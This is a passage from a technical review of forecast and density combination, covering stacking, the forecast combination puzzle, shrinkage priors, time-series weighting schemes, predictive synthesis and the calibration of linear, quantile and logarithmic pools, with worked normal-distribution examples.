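The usual explanation for the puzzle is estimation error. *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) argues on theoretical grounds that weights calculated from data are random, which can bias the combination even if every original forecast is unbiased, and which increases its variance. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, point out that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights offer little gain. The condition n > d/(2G) implies the same for densities. In the example above, a loss of 0.005 nats matters because the possible gain is also 0.005 nats.

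The gain is small when the models are about equally good and all differ by about the same degree. Krüger proves a version of this for kernel scores, a family that includes the CRPS but not the log score. If all the forecasts have the same expected score, the best fixed weights maximise the expected disagreement among them, and under a further assumption those weights are equal. In the running example, equal weights would be best under the log score if the true mean were 3.5.

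Researchers may also fail to detect an advantage from estimating weights even when one exists, a problem that Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) study in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They simulated series in which each value depends on the previous two, and pooled two normal forecasts that each used only one of those values. They estimated the models and weights on half of each series and compared the pool with fixed-weight pools on the other half. When the best weight was 0.25, their test rejected equal weights in favor of the estimated weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000, for both log score and squared error.

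Their explanation is that the score is flat at its maximum, so small errors in the weights hardly change it. Noise from estimating the models' own parameters can then exceed the difference in score between two sets of weights. The test statistic also does not follow the normal distribution researchers usually assume. When the fixed weights were the best ones, a test designed to reject them 5% of the time almost never did.

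The difference between stacking and equal weights is hard to detect even with N(3,1) and N(4,1), which have no parameters to estimate. The best weights, if known in advance, would beat equal weights by an average of 0.005 nats per observation, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 1,100 test observations to have a 50% chance of detecting this difference, eleven times as many as stacking needs to match equal weights. So a finding of "no significant difference" between stacking and equal weights in a study with a few hundred observations is little evidence about which is better.

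Frazier and colleagues recommend estimating the weights and the models' parameters together in one step. Using the S&P 500 data that Geweke and Amisano had studied, they found the puzzle in density forecasts from some classes of volatility model, and it disappeared with one-step estimation. They say that one-step combinations will always beat equal weights except in trivial cases, but this claim can only be about large samples. In simulations by Yao and colleagues with 3 to 50 observations, mixtures fitted in one step predicted worse than stacking. One-step estimation also requires access to the models themselves, not only to their densities.

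### Noise in the held-out densities

The d/(2n) formula treats the candidate densities as fixed. Most real candidates have parameters fitted to the data, so the table of held-out densities is uncertain too. If a sample's mean happens to be too high, a fitted N(θ,1) will be centred too high. The held-out observations come from the same sample, so they are also too high on average and cannot reveal the error.

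The fast LOO approximation adds its own error when there are fewer than about five observations per parameter. Yao and colleagues compared LOO scores with scores on 200 new observations, using simulated regressions with 20 variables and samples of 30 to 200. In the smallest samples the two scores differed greatly, by an amount that depended on the complexity of the model. This is a problem for stacking because an error that differs between models shifts weight from one to another. Refitting the models to obtain exact LOO densities removes the approximation error but not the sampling noise. Yao and colleagues left a remedy for the resulting instability to future research.

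### Priors on the weights

A forecaster can stabilise the weights by adding the logarithm of a prior to the total held-out log score. With the same Dirichlet parameter α for each of K models, the objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_{ik}\;+\;(\alpha-1)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log w_k .$$

At α = 1, the maximum gives the ordinary stacking weights. Larger values of α pull the weights towards equality, which also increases the total weight of any duplicated model.

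Near equal weights, the prior's penalty acts like extra observations that all favour an equal split. In the running example, we estimate that the best prior strength is equivalent to about 100 observations, or α of about 10. This reduces the loss due to estimation from 1/(2n) to about 1/(2(n + 100)). With 20 observations, the forecast with this prior loses 0.015 nats, compared with 0.036 for stacking and 0.016 for equal weights. With 100 observations, it loses 0.014, while the other two each lose 0.016.

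The best strength for the prior depends on how far the ideal weights are from equal, which the forecaster doesn't know. But a poor guess need not do much harm. With α = 50 and 100 observations, the loss is still only about 0.015 nats, and the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

Shrinkage can also pull some weights towards zero, as with the sparse Dirichlet prior that Yao and colleagues mention. Yang and Dunson proposed this prior for point forecasts, where their method achieves the best possible worst-case squared error among weighted averages. The prior suits a list with a few good models and many useless ones. With two useful models, such as N(3,1) and N(4,1), it wrongly pushes one of the weights towards zero.

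Research on point forecasts has combined the two ideas. Lee and Lee describe Diebold and Shin's "egalitarian lasso", which can screen out redundant forecasts before shrinking the remaining weights towards 1/K. Lee and Lee's own method starts from the simple average and adds selected parts of individual forecasts that the average misses. This method improved on the average for monthly US economic series. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated series for which the right weights are known, which avoids estimating weights from the series being forecast.

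### Vassend's divergence-based weights

The method in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* tries to keep stacking's large-sample behaviour while needing less data. Vassend fits each model to all the data and uses the densities p̂ₖ(yᵢ) that these fits give to the same observations. Such densities are too high, so the method needs a correction for each model's "optimism", the amount by which its total in-sample log score exceeds its total on n new observations. The weights minimise

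$$\sum_{k} w_k\log\frac{w_k}{w_k^{\mathrm{op}}}\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k} w_k\,\hat p_k(y_i),\qquad w_k^{\mathrm{op}}=\frac{e^{-\mathrm{op}_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathrm{op}_j}},$$

where opₖ is the estimated optimism of model k. The first term is the KL divergence between the weights and a set of prior weights that penalises optimistic models. The second rewards mixtures that fit the data. The problem is convex and has a unique solution.

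Either cross-validation or an information criterion can supply the optimism estimates. Under AIC, a model's optimism is its number of parameters, so a model with five more parameters than another starts with 1/148 of the other's prior weight. Vassend used five-fold cross-validation in the main experiments, but says that AIC often predicts better in small samples.

The argument for this penalty is that if the method must give all the weight to one model, it should choose the model that ordinary selection would choose after correcting for optimism. Within a broad family of divergences, only KL divergence with a multiplier of exactly one always leads to that choice. The argument is weaker for mixtures, because a mixture's optimism is not generally the weighted average of its members' optimism.

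Vassend also derives a bound on the expected loss. When all the models overfit badly, the distance from the prior weights dominates this bound, so it is sensible to keep the estimated weights close to the prior ones. As n grows, the penalty becomes negligible and the objective converges to the mixture's expected loss, as the stacking objective does.

N(3,1) and N(4,1) have no parameters and therefore no optimism, so the prior weights are equal. The penalty is then equivalent to only about six observations. At n = 20 it reduces the loss from 0.036 to about 0.027 nats, which is still well above the 0.016 for equal weights. Larger gains require fitted models that differ in optimism.

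The first experiment used regressions on simulated data with 20 predictors. Each run combined ten models with one to five randomly chosen predictors, fitted to between 10 and 200 observations. Over 1,000 runs, stacking and the new method had about the same squared error in large samples, and both beat weights proportional to the exponential of each model's cross-validated score. In very small samples, stacking was substantially worse than the other two. In a separate simulation, the new method's weights varied less between samples than stacking weights at every sample size.

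Vassend then combined six classifiers, including logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, on 12 public data sets. Each score is averaged over 100 to 1,000 random splits into training and test data. The table shows log losses, which are log scores with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Data set | Observations | Vassend's weights | Stacking | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
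| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Heart failure | 299 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| Breast cancer | 682 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| Wine quality | 1,599 | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.418 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Mean of all 12 | | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.344 |

The new method beat stacking on nine data sets, tied to three decimals on one, and lost on the two largest. Its biggest leads, 0.017 and 0.011 nats, were on the two smallest. Lower error in estimating the weights could plausibly explain leads of this size. For the cervical cancer data, with d = 5 free weights and n ≈ 55 training observations, the expected loss from estimating the weights is about d/(2n) = 0.045 nats, and it should be lower if the best weight for some models is zero. The comparison omitted equal weights, which is a serious gap because equal weights often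 forecast better than estimated ones, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle.

Vassend repeated the 15-predictor regressions of Yao and colleagues in a Bayesian version. With one-predictor models, the new method was best in small samples and matched stacking in large ones. With nested models, all the methods were about equal when there were more than 25 observations. Pseudo-BMA+ beat stacking on the one-predictor models with fewer than 100 observations, whereas in the original experiment stacking was best even in small samples. The stacking results agreed in both studies, but Pseudo-BMA+ did much better in the repeat, and Vassend could not find out why.

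In other checks, doubling the penalty helped in small samples and hurt in larger ones. Replacing the optimism-based prior weights with equal ones made predictions much worse, so the method needs the correction for overfitting when it uses in-sample densities.

### Gibbs-posterior stacking

Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, put a full probability distribution on the weights. A Gibbs posterior replaces the likelihood in Bayes' theorem with the exponential of a loss:

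$$\pi_n(w)\ \propto\ \exp\{-\eta\, n\, S_n(w)\}\,\pi(w).$$

Here π(w) is the prior and Sₙ(w) is the mixture's average loss on past data. They use the CRPS instead of the log score and forecast with the posterior mean of the weights. The learning rate η sets the influence of the data relative to the prior. Because the CRPS is measured in the units of the outcome, changing those units changes this balance unless η changes too. They prove that, for independent data and fixed candidate densities, the posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest expected CRPS.

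They compared Gibbs stacking with equal weights, BMA and adaptive variable selection (AVS), which weights each model by the exponential of its score. In the first simulation, the data came from a mixture of N(3,1) and N(6.5,1), and the six candidates had means of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. AVS did well in small samples but got worse as its weights concentrated on one model. As the sample grew, Gibbs stacking was clearly better than AVS and BMA on both CRPS and log score.

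Another simulation tested shrinkage by combining four models' one-week-ahead forecasts of infections in 3,000 artificial epidemics, starting with very little data. With a flat prior, Gibbs stacking did worse than in the first simulation. With a Dirichlet parameter of 50 for each model, which pulls the weights strongly towards equality, it had the best average score in most weeks. The flat prior and AVS looked best by median score, so the strong prior mainly prevented occasional very bad forecasts. Forecasts from the strong prior were less well calibrated than those from the flat prior.

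The real data came from the 2023–24 FluSight competition, in which research teams forecast flu hospitalisations for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Wadsworth and Niemi used a flat prior to combine one-week-ahead forecasts from teams that had submitted every week. Gibbs stacking had the best average CRPS in 31 of 53 regions, BMA in 17 and AVS in five. Equal weights had the best in none and the worst in 36.

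Learned weights beat equal ones here with fewer than 30 weeks of data, which is a counterexample to the puzzle. However, the 53 regions shared one flu season, so they are far from independent tests. The study supports learning the weights in this setting, but it left out ordinary stacking, so it does not show whether the Gibbs posterior improves on simply optimising them.

### Pseudo-BMA+ as a fallback

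Pseudo-BMA+ needs no numerical optimisation and no choice of prior strength. In the running example, its weight of 0.64 on N(3,1) at 15 observations is close to the ideal 0.62, but this is partly a coincidence, because the weight keeps rising towards one with more data. Pseudo-BMA+ is therefore a reasonable low-computation choice while data are scarce, but a poor one later unless a single model really is best. The simulations conflict, so it is unclear how often it beats stacking in small samples.

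### Lists that grow faster than the data

Minsuk Shin, a discussant of the stacking paper, worried about regressions in which the number of possible predictors p grows with the sample size n. Stacking's large-sample theory assumes a fixed list of models, but p predictors give 2ᵖ regressions. If p grows faster than n, the estimated scores may not converge for all of these models at once, and some poor models will look good by chance. Because LOO, like AIC, is not consistent, Shin also warned of many false discoveries.

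When there are more models than observations, stacking can pick out a different model for almost every observation, and the d/(2n) approximation no longer applies.

Calculating 2ᵖ sets of densities also takes a lot of computation. Shin suggested shortlisting models with a standard Bayesian search and then stacking them, but noted that such searches favour models with high marginal likelihood, which may not predict best.

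In their reply, Yao and colleagues accepted that stacking so many models can take a lot of computation and be theoretically inconsistent. This did not worry them much, because they would instead fit one larger model with all the predictors. They added that they designed stacking for prediction and do not recommend it for selecting models.

That is a good answer for regressions, where the larger model is easy to write down, but it does not help a forecaster who has 200 forecasts from outside teams and 50 past outcomes. They could drop the clearly poor forecasts and average the rest, which Lee and Lee say can significantly improve point forecasts. They could also group similar forecasts and estimate weights for only a few groups. With five groups, d/(2n) is at most 0.04 nats.

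## Stacking forecasts of time series

Stacking usually takes its weights from leave-one-out (LOO) densities, which suit observations in no particular order. In a yearly series, leaving out 1990 means predicting it from both earlier and later years, and a forecaster never has the later ones. LOO is still a fair test for filling a gap or understanding the series as a whole, as in Yao and colleagues' example of asking whether more babies are born on certain special days.

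### Filling a gap and forecasting

Predicting a value in a time series is much easier when the later values are known. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) simulates a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a standard normal shock. If we ignore a small measurement error, predicting a missing value from those on both sides has an error variance of 1/(1 + 0.9²), or 0.55, compared with 1 for forecasting the next value and 4.6 for forecasting ten steps ahead. To address this, the paper leaves out a group of neighbouring points along with the one being predicted.

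LOO's overstatement of forecast accuracy can distort the weights because it is larger for some models than for others. Suppose the coefficient is 0.4 instead of 0.9 and the candidates are a random walk, which centres its forecast on the latest value, and a constant model, which gives the same normal distribution at every date. Each model's forecast variance equals its mean squared error one step ahead. Under LOO, the random walk predicts a missing value from the average of its two neighbours and beats the constant model by 0.105 nats per observation, but it is 0.091 nats worse at forecasting the next value. Selection by LOO would choose the wrong model, and stacking on LOO densities would credit the random walk for accuracy that depends on a later value, which is unavailable when forecasting.

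### Scoring each forecast from the past alone

The remedy is to replace each LOO density with the density a model gave to an observation before it occurred. With T observations, of which the first L serve only to train the models, the stacking weights for one-step-ahead forecasts are

$$\hat w=\arg\max_{w}\sum_{t=L+1}^{T}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},M_k).$$

For forecasts of the next m observations together, the objective becomes

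$$\sum_{t=L}^{T-m}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_{t+1},\ldots,y_{t+m}\mid y_{1:t},M_k).$$

A forecaster who cares only about the value m steps ahead can use the density of y_{t+m} alone. The best weights can differ between horizons, because a model that forecasts next month well may forecast next year poorly.

The training window keeps forecasts that depend mostly on the priors out of the objective. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, use a window of 20 years for the water level of Lake Huron, which has 98 yearly measurements from 1875 to 1972. They scored a single model. With several models, a full schedule could run as follows:

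1. Fit every model to 1875–1894 and record the density each gives to the 1895 level.
2. Add the 1895 level, update the fits and record the densities for 1896. Continue to 1972, which gives a table with 78 rows.
3. Estimate the weights from the first 40 rows, 1895 to 1934, and use them to forecast 1935.
4. Add the 1935 row, re-estimate the weights and forecast 1936. Continue to 1972, which gives 38 forecasts that test the pool.

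Without the last two steps, the forecaster would score the pool on the same years that determined its weights. The single split that Barigou and colleagues used for death rates requires far fewer model fits, but the weights depend on how well the models performed in one decade.

### Avoiding a refit at every date

The Lake Huron schedule takes 78 fits per model. Bürkner and colleagues reduce this with the same Pareto-smoothed importance sampling that speeds up LOO. Suppose the last fit used the data up to date s. To forecast from a later date t, they keep the simulated parameter values θ from that fit and weight each one by how well it predicted the observations since then:

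$$r_t(\theta)=\prod_{j=s+1}^{t}p(y_j\mid y_{1:j-1},\theta).$$

As t moves away from s, the weight becomes increasingly concentrated on a few parameter values. When the Pareto shape parameter exceeds 0.7, the usual warning level, the model is refitted to the data up to t and the process restarts from there.

For Lake Huron, the exact total log score was −93.48, and the approximation gave −93.62 with three refits. LOO gave −88.9, about 4.6 nats too high. For cherry-blossom dates in Japan since the ninth century, the approximation needed six refits for 727 forecasts, and its total was within a nat of the exact −2345.7. It was somewhat less accurate for forecasts of four years at once.

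In simulations with 200 observations, the method needed refits at no more than 3% of dates. Running it backwards from a fit to all the data required refits at up to 18% of dates, because the posterior from that fit is too narrow to approximate one based on fewer data. LOO overstated accuracy most for series with a trend. But Bürkner and colleagues always fitted the model that had generated the simulated data, so these results are little guide to how often a badly wrong model would need refitting.

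### One table of densities, two kinds of weight

Once the table of one-step densities exists, BMA and stacking can both use it. Write p_tk for the density that model k gave to observation t. With equal prior probabilities, the BMA weights are proportional to

$$\prod_{t}p_{tk},$$

while the stacking weights maximise

$$\prod_{t}\sum_{k}w_k\,p_{tk}.$$

BMA multiplies each model's densities over all dates and then compares the products, whereas stacking takes a weighted average of the models' densities at each date and then multiplies the averages. With two models and 78 dates, expanding the stacking product gives 2⁷⁸ terms, one for each way of assigning a model to every date. BMA includes only the two assignments that use the same model throughout.

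Marco Ferreira, a discussant of the stacking paper, proposed using disagreement between BMA and stacking weights as a diagnostic. If a model has a posterior probability near one but a much smaller stacking weight, it is probably the closest candidate to the truth, but it misses something important. Suppose model A gives a density of 0.4 to 60 observations and 0.1 to 40 others, and model B does the reverse. Model A's total log density is 27.7 nats higher, so BMA gives it nearly all the weight, while stacking gives it a weight of 0.67.

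The order of the rows does not affect either set of weights, so Ferreira recommends plotting the densities over time. If the dates on which model B does well are scattered and the observations are extreme, model A's tails are probably too thin. If those dates come in long runs, the process may have regimes, and a Markov-switching model, which moves between regimes at random, may fit better. The fixed pool in this example has an average log score of −1.37, compared with −0.92 for a forecaster who always knew which model to use.

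Simpler problems can also trigger the diagnostic. With data from N(3.4,1), which have no outliers or regimes, BMA converges on N(3,1) while stacking gives that model a weight of only 0.62, because both candidates have the wrong mean. A near-duplicate of the leading model can also take some of its stacking weight, so the forecaster should check for one before looking for regimes.

### The case against fixed weights

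Kenichiro McAlinn, Knut Are Aastveit and Mike West wrote in the same discussion that they had often seen BMA settle quickly on the wrong model and fail to adapt when a series changed. Lennart Hoogerheide and Herman van Dijk extended the criticism to stacking, arguing that any fixed weighting is sensitive to bad forecasts, and extremely sensitive to very bad ones, so the weights should be learned over time. Their claim about sensitivity is too strong for the log score if another model in the pool still forecasts well. If a model with 90% of the weight fails completely, the pool scores at most 2.3 nats below a model with the other 10%. But the pool can lose that much at every date until the weights change.

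For example, if the first 50 observations come from N(3,1) and the next 50 from N(4,1), the forecast after 75 observations should put all its weight on N(4,1). BMA's log odds at that point still favour N(3,1) by 12.5 nats on average, which corresponds to a weight of about four in a million on N(4,1). Stacking gives N(4,1) a weight of about one third.

The simplest way to adapt is to discount old scores. Wadsworth and Niemi multiply the score from j weeks ago by 0.98ʲ when they combine flu forecasts, so the first week of a 30-week season counts 56% as much as the last. They took this factor from earlier work, and their results do not show how much the discounting alone helped.

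Discounting has a permanent cost. With a discount factor α, the weights are about as noisy as if they came from (1 + α)/(1 − α) equally weighted observations, however long the series:

| Discount factor | Equivalent number of observations | Expected loss per free weight, nats | Observations until a new regime has half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.003 | 69 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 0.005 | 34 |
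| 0.95 | 39 | 0.013 | 14 |

The last column assumes a switch from N(3,1) to N(4,1) after a long spell of N(3,1). If the data always come from N(3.4,1), the best fixed weights beat equal weights by only 0.005 nats, and a discount factor of 0.98 cancels this gain. Moving weights help only when the models' relative performance changes enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the loss from discounting.

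### Weights that move over time

In their reply, Yao and colleagues suggested giving each date its own weights and penalising changes between dates. The objective is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_{k}w_{tk}\,p_{tk}\;-\;\tau\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert .$$

At τ = 0, all the weight at each date goes to the model that gave that date's observation the highest density, which is useless for forecasting. A very large τ restores fixed weights. In the example with a change after 50 observations, a complete switch at the right date gains about 11 nats over equal weights, so with the Euclidean norm it is worth making if τ is below about 8. The problem stays concave, so it is still easy to solve. Yao and colleagues offered this as a quick fix without testing it on data, and the forecaster still has to choose τ.

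Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016), in *Dynamic prediction pools*, treat the weight as an unobserved quantity with its own probability model. For two models, the pool at date t is

$$p(y_t\mid\lambda_t)=\lambda_t\,p_{t1}+(1-\lambda_t)\,p_{t2},\qquad \lambda_t=\Phi(x_t),$$

$$x_t=(1-\rho)\mu+\rho\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,1).$$

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, every value of λ_t is equally likely before any data are observed. The parameter ρ controls how slowly the weight moves, and at ρ = 1 the weight never changes. After each observation, the forecaster updates the distribution of x_t by Bayes' theorem, then projects it forward to get the weight for the next forecast. Unlike in a fixed pool, the weight moves back towards its long-run value as the forecast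 horizon grows.

Del Negro and colleagues combined two versions of a macroeconomic model, using weights that could change over time, to forecast US output growth and inflation from 1992 to 2011. One version included financial frictions (obstacles to borrowing) and the other did not. The researchers found strong evidence that the weights changed. The version with frictions forecast better in periods of financial distress and worse in calm ones. This pattern makes economic sense, so the result is more convincing than a change in weights alone would be. However, two decades contain few episodes of financial distress, so there is little data for learning when to switch between the models.

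### Dynamic predictive synthesis

Predictive synthesis, which treats each model's forecast as evidence about the outcome, also has a version for time series. McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, draw a value x_tk from each model's predictive density and relate these draws to the outcome by a regression whose coefficients change over time:

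$$y_t=\theta_{t0}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{tk}\,x_{tk}+\nu_t,\qquad \nu_t\sim N(0,v_t),$$

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\omega_t,\qquad \omega_t\sim N(0,v_tW_t).$$

The coefficients follow a random walk, and a discount factor sets the size of its steps through W_t. The coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. The intercept θ_t0 can correct an error that all the models share. For example, if every model overestimates inflation, the regression can bring the mean forecast below the lowest model mean, which a linear pool cannot do.

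McAlinn and West tested Bayesian predictive synthesis on quarterly US inflation, combining four simple regressions. All four used past inflation, and two also used interest rates and unemployment. They trained the models on data from 1961 to early 1977, used the data from then until 1989 to start learning how to combine them, and tested the forecasts from 1990 to 2014, updating the models and the combination each quarter. For forecasts four quarters ahead, they fitted a separate synthesis to the models' four-quarter forecasts. At both the one-quarter and four-quarter horizons, the synthesis improved point forecasts by at least 10% over each of the four models, BMA, equal-weight pools and an earlier method with time-varying weights. Its density forecasts also had better log scores.

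This is good evidence against BMA and equal weights in a series with several recessions. However, the comparison did not include a pool with weights fitted to the log score, so it does not show how much of the gain came from letting the coefficients change over time and how much from including an intercept or allowing negative coefficients. McAlinn and West also chose their priors and discount factors partly because those settings forecast well, though they report that nearby values led to the same main conclusions. The data were the revised figures available in 2015, which a forecaster in 1990 would not have had.

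*A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025) builds on the same structure to forecast exchange rates, and *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) extends it to quantiles, such as the level that growth has a 5% chance of falling below.

### Guarantees for any sequence of data

Philip Dawid objected to LOO even outside time series, arguing that cross-validation has little foundational theory and does not extend easily to dependent data. His alternative is to score forecasts that each use only earlier observations. This does not assume that a true distribution exists, and the observations can be put in an arbitrary order if they have no natural one. If a true distribution does exist, the parameter value with the best forecasting record approaches the one closest to the truth under very broad conditions, usually without assuming that long-run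 averages converge.

Dawid cited theorems on prediction with expert advice. Under suitable conditions, these give a strategy whose average score approaches that of the best fixed parameter value in hindsight, whatever the data. BMA has the same kind of guarantee relative to the best single model.

Ordinary stacking has no such guarantee. After one observation, it gives all the weight to whichever model did better, and if that model gives the next observation almost no probability, the loss has no limit. Averaging over the possible weights solves this. With two models, start with a uniform prior on the weight w, update it by the pool's one-step densities, and forecast with the posterior mean. By the chain rule, these forecasts multiply to the average over w of the stacking product. In the expanded product, an assignment that uses model 1 on j of the T dates has the factor wʲ(1 − w)^{T−j}.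 Its average and its largest possible value satisfy

$$\int_0^1 w^{j}(1-w)^{T-j}\,dw=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{j}},\qquad \max_w\, w^{j}(1-w)^{T-j}\le\frac{1}{\binom{T}{j}} .$$

The inequality holds because a binomial probability cannot exceed one. Every term's average is therefore at least 1/(T + 1) of its maximum, so the total log score is at most log(T + 1) below that of the best fixed pool. This bound is 4.4 nats for 78 forecasts and 6.9 for 1,000, and the average shortfall per forecast goes to zero as T grows. With K models, the bound is (K − 1) log(T + 1). The proof requires one-step densities and does not work with LOO densities, because their product is not a probability for the whole series.

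The best fixed pool is a poor standard if the models' relative performance changes over time. A better standard is the best schedule for switching between models, and the switch distribution can come close to it by applying BMA to the schedules. For two models and 100 observations, there are 200 schedules with at most one switch. Giving them equal prior probabilities keeps the total log score within log 200, or 5.3 nats, of the best schedule's score for any data. If the two models are N(3,1) and N(4,1) and the data move from the first to the second halfway through, ordinary BMA ends about 22 nats behind the true schedule on average.

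All these guarantees apply to the past record as a whole. Yao and colleagues replied that the average score of past forecasts differs from the expected score of the next one unless the process is stationary. They recommended modelling a non-stationary process with a non-stationary model, but conceded that every model will leave out some trends that occur. In the example where the mean changes, this would involve adding a candidate whose mean can drift. That candidate could follow the series from 3 to 4 and then to 5, a mean that no weighting of N(3,1) and N(4,1) can reach.

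## Whether a weighted mixture and the log score are the right choices

Anyone who stacks by log score has chosen, before seeing any data, to combine the candidates by averaging their densities and to judge the result by log score. In the N(3.4,1) example, averaging the densities loses 0.011 nats per forecast, however much data there is. The best mixture of N(3,1) and N(4,1) has a variance of about 1.24 instead of 1, and its 90% interval, from about 1.6 to 5.2, contains 93% of outcomes.

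### Why pools of good forecasts are too wide

A forecast is calibrated if outcomes fall below its 10% quantile 10% of the time, below its median half the time, and so on. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and Y the outcome, this means Z = F(Y) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. A smaller variance means outcomes land near the middle of the forecast too often, so the forecast is too wide.

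Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated densities is never calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, give a shorter proof that also shows the direction of the error. The pool's Z is the weighted average of its members' Z values, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_k w_k Z_k\Big)=\sum_{j}\sum_{k} w_j w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_j,Z_k)\ \le\ \max_k \mathrm{Var}(Z_k).$$

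If every member is calibrated, the right-hand side is 1/12. The two sides are equal only if the Z values are perfectly correlated. Because the Z values are uniform, they would then be identical, and so would the forecasts. A pool of calibrated forecasts that differ is therefore always too wide.

Suppose Y = A + B + ε, where A, B and ε are independent standard normal variables. One forecaster sees only A and forecasts N(A,2), and another sees only B and forecasts N(B,2). Both forecasts are calibrated. By symmetry, the best fixed weights are equal.

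| Forecast | Average stated variance | Mean squared error | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(A,2) or N(B,2) alone | 2 | 2 | −1.77 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.69 |
| N((A+B)/2, 2) | 2 | 1.5 | −1.64 |
| N((A+B)/2, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.62 |
| N(A+B, 1), using both facts | 1 | 1 | −1.42 |

The mixture is more accurate than either forecast but has a larger variance than either. Krüger proves a general version of this result for kernel scores such as squared error and the CRPS. If the accuracy implied by each forecast's own distribution is correct on average, the mixture understates its accuracy by twice the expected disagreement among the forecasts. Disagreement counts twice because it both widens the mixture and improves its score. In this example, the expected disagreement is 0.5, so the mixture's average variance of 2.5 exceeds its mean squared error of 1.5 by 1.

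The extra width is useful when the members are overconfident, which Gneiting and Ranjan think helps explain why linear pools have done well in practice. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that a pool can remain overconfident if its members are overconfident and too similar. A linear pool also cannot correct members that are all too wide, because it is at least as dispersed as the least dispersed of them.

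### Averaging quantiles

Robert Winkler and three co-authors, in the discussion of the paper by Yao and colleagues, proposed averaging the candidates' quantiles instead of their densities. The u-quantile of N(3,1) is 3 + Φ⁻¹(u), and that of N(4,1) is 4 + Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of N(0,1). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4,

$$0.6\,\big(3+\Phi^{-1}(u)\big)+0.4\,\big(4+\Phi^{-1}(u)\big)=3.4+\Phi^{-1}(u),$$

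which is the quantile function of N(3.4,1). The combination recovers the truth exactly.

Winkler and co-authors object that a mixture treats one of the candidate models as true. They think it more realistic that no model is true but each contains some useful information. In their example, several forecasters each see a private sample from the same normal distribution. Someone who had seen all the samples would issue a forecast whose quantiles are a linear combination of the forecasters' quantiles and means and the prior mean. Only the weights on the quantiles have to be positive.

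Quantile averaging succeeds in the running example only because the candidates have the right shape and differ only in location. If half the outcomes instead came from N(1,1) and half from N(8,1), an equal mixture of those two candidates would be exactly right, while averaging their quantiles would give N(4.5,1). That forecast puts 68% of its probability between 3.5 and 5.5, where only 0.6% of outcomes would fall.

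Averaging quantiles doesn't guarantee calibration either. In the example with A and B, it gives N((A+B)/2, 2) (the third row of the table), which is better than the mixture but still too wide. Krüger proves that, under the CRPS, if each forecast's stated uncertainty matches its actual accuracy, averaging their quantiles gives a forecast that is at least as confident as the mixture but still underconfident, except in some unusual cases.

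Estimating the weights is no harder than for stacking. With N(3,1) and N(4,1), choosing a weight amounts to estimating the mean of a normal distribution, so the expected loss is about 1/(2n) nats, with no further loss that persists as n grows. Winkler and co-authors suggest fitting the weights by a quantile score such as the pinball loss, which multiplies the distance between the outcome and the u-quantile by u when the outcome is above the quantile and by 1 − u when it is below. This loss is convex in the quantile, and the combined quantile is linear in the weights, so any local minimum is a global one.

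### Recalibrated and logarithmic pools

Another remedy is to keep the linear pool and correct its width afterwards. The beta-transformed linear pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting introduced, has the distribution function

$$G(y)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_k w_k F_k(y)\Big),$$

where B is the distribution function of a beta distribution. Setting α = β = 1 gives the ordinary pool, and larger equal values move probability towards the middle. The forecaster estimates α and β along with the weights. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) does this for weather forecasts by minimising the average CRPS over a training period.

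*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) says that this method produces a calibrated forecast, but the underlying theorem is weaker. Gneiting and Ranjan show that suitable parameters can always give Z the right variance, which does not make Z uniform. *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) points out this gap and replaces the single beta distribution with a mixture of them, which is more flexible but has more parameters to estimate.

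A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the densities and rescales the result so that it integrates to one:

$$p_w(y)=\frac{1}{C(w)}\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k},\qquad C(w)=\int\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k}\,dy .$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on N(3,1) and N(4,1), the pool is again exactly N(3.4,1). The constant C(w) is at most one, so the pool's log score exceeds the weighted average of its members' scores by the same amount, −log C(w), at every outcome. Here that amount is 0.12 nats.

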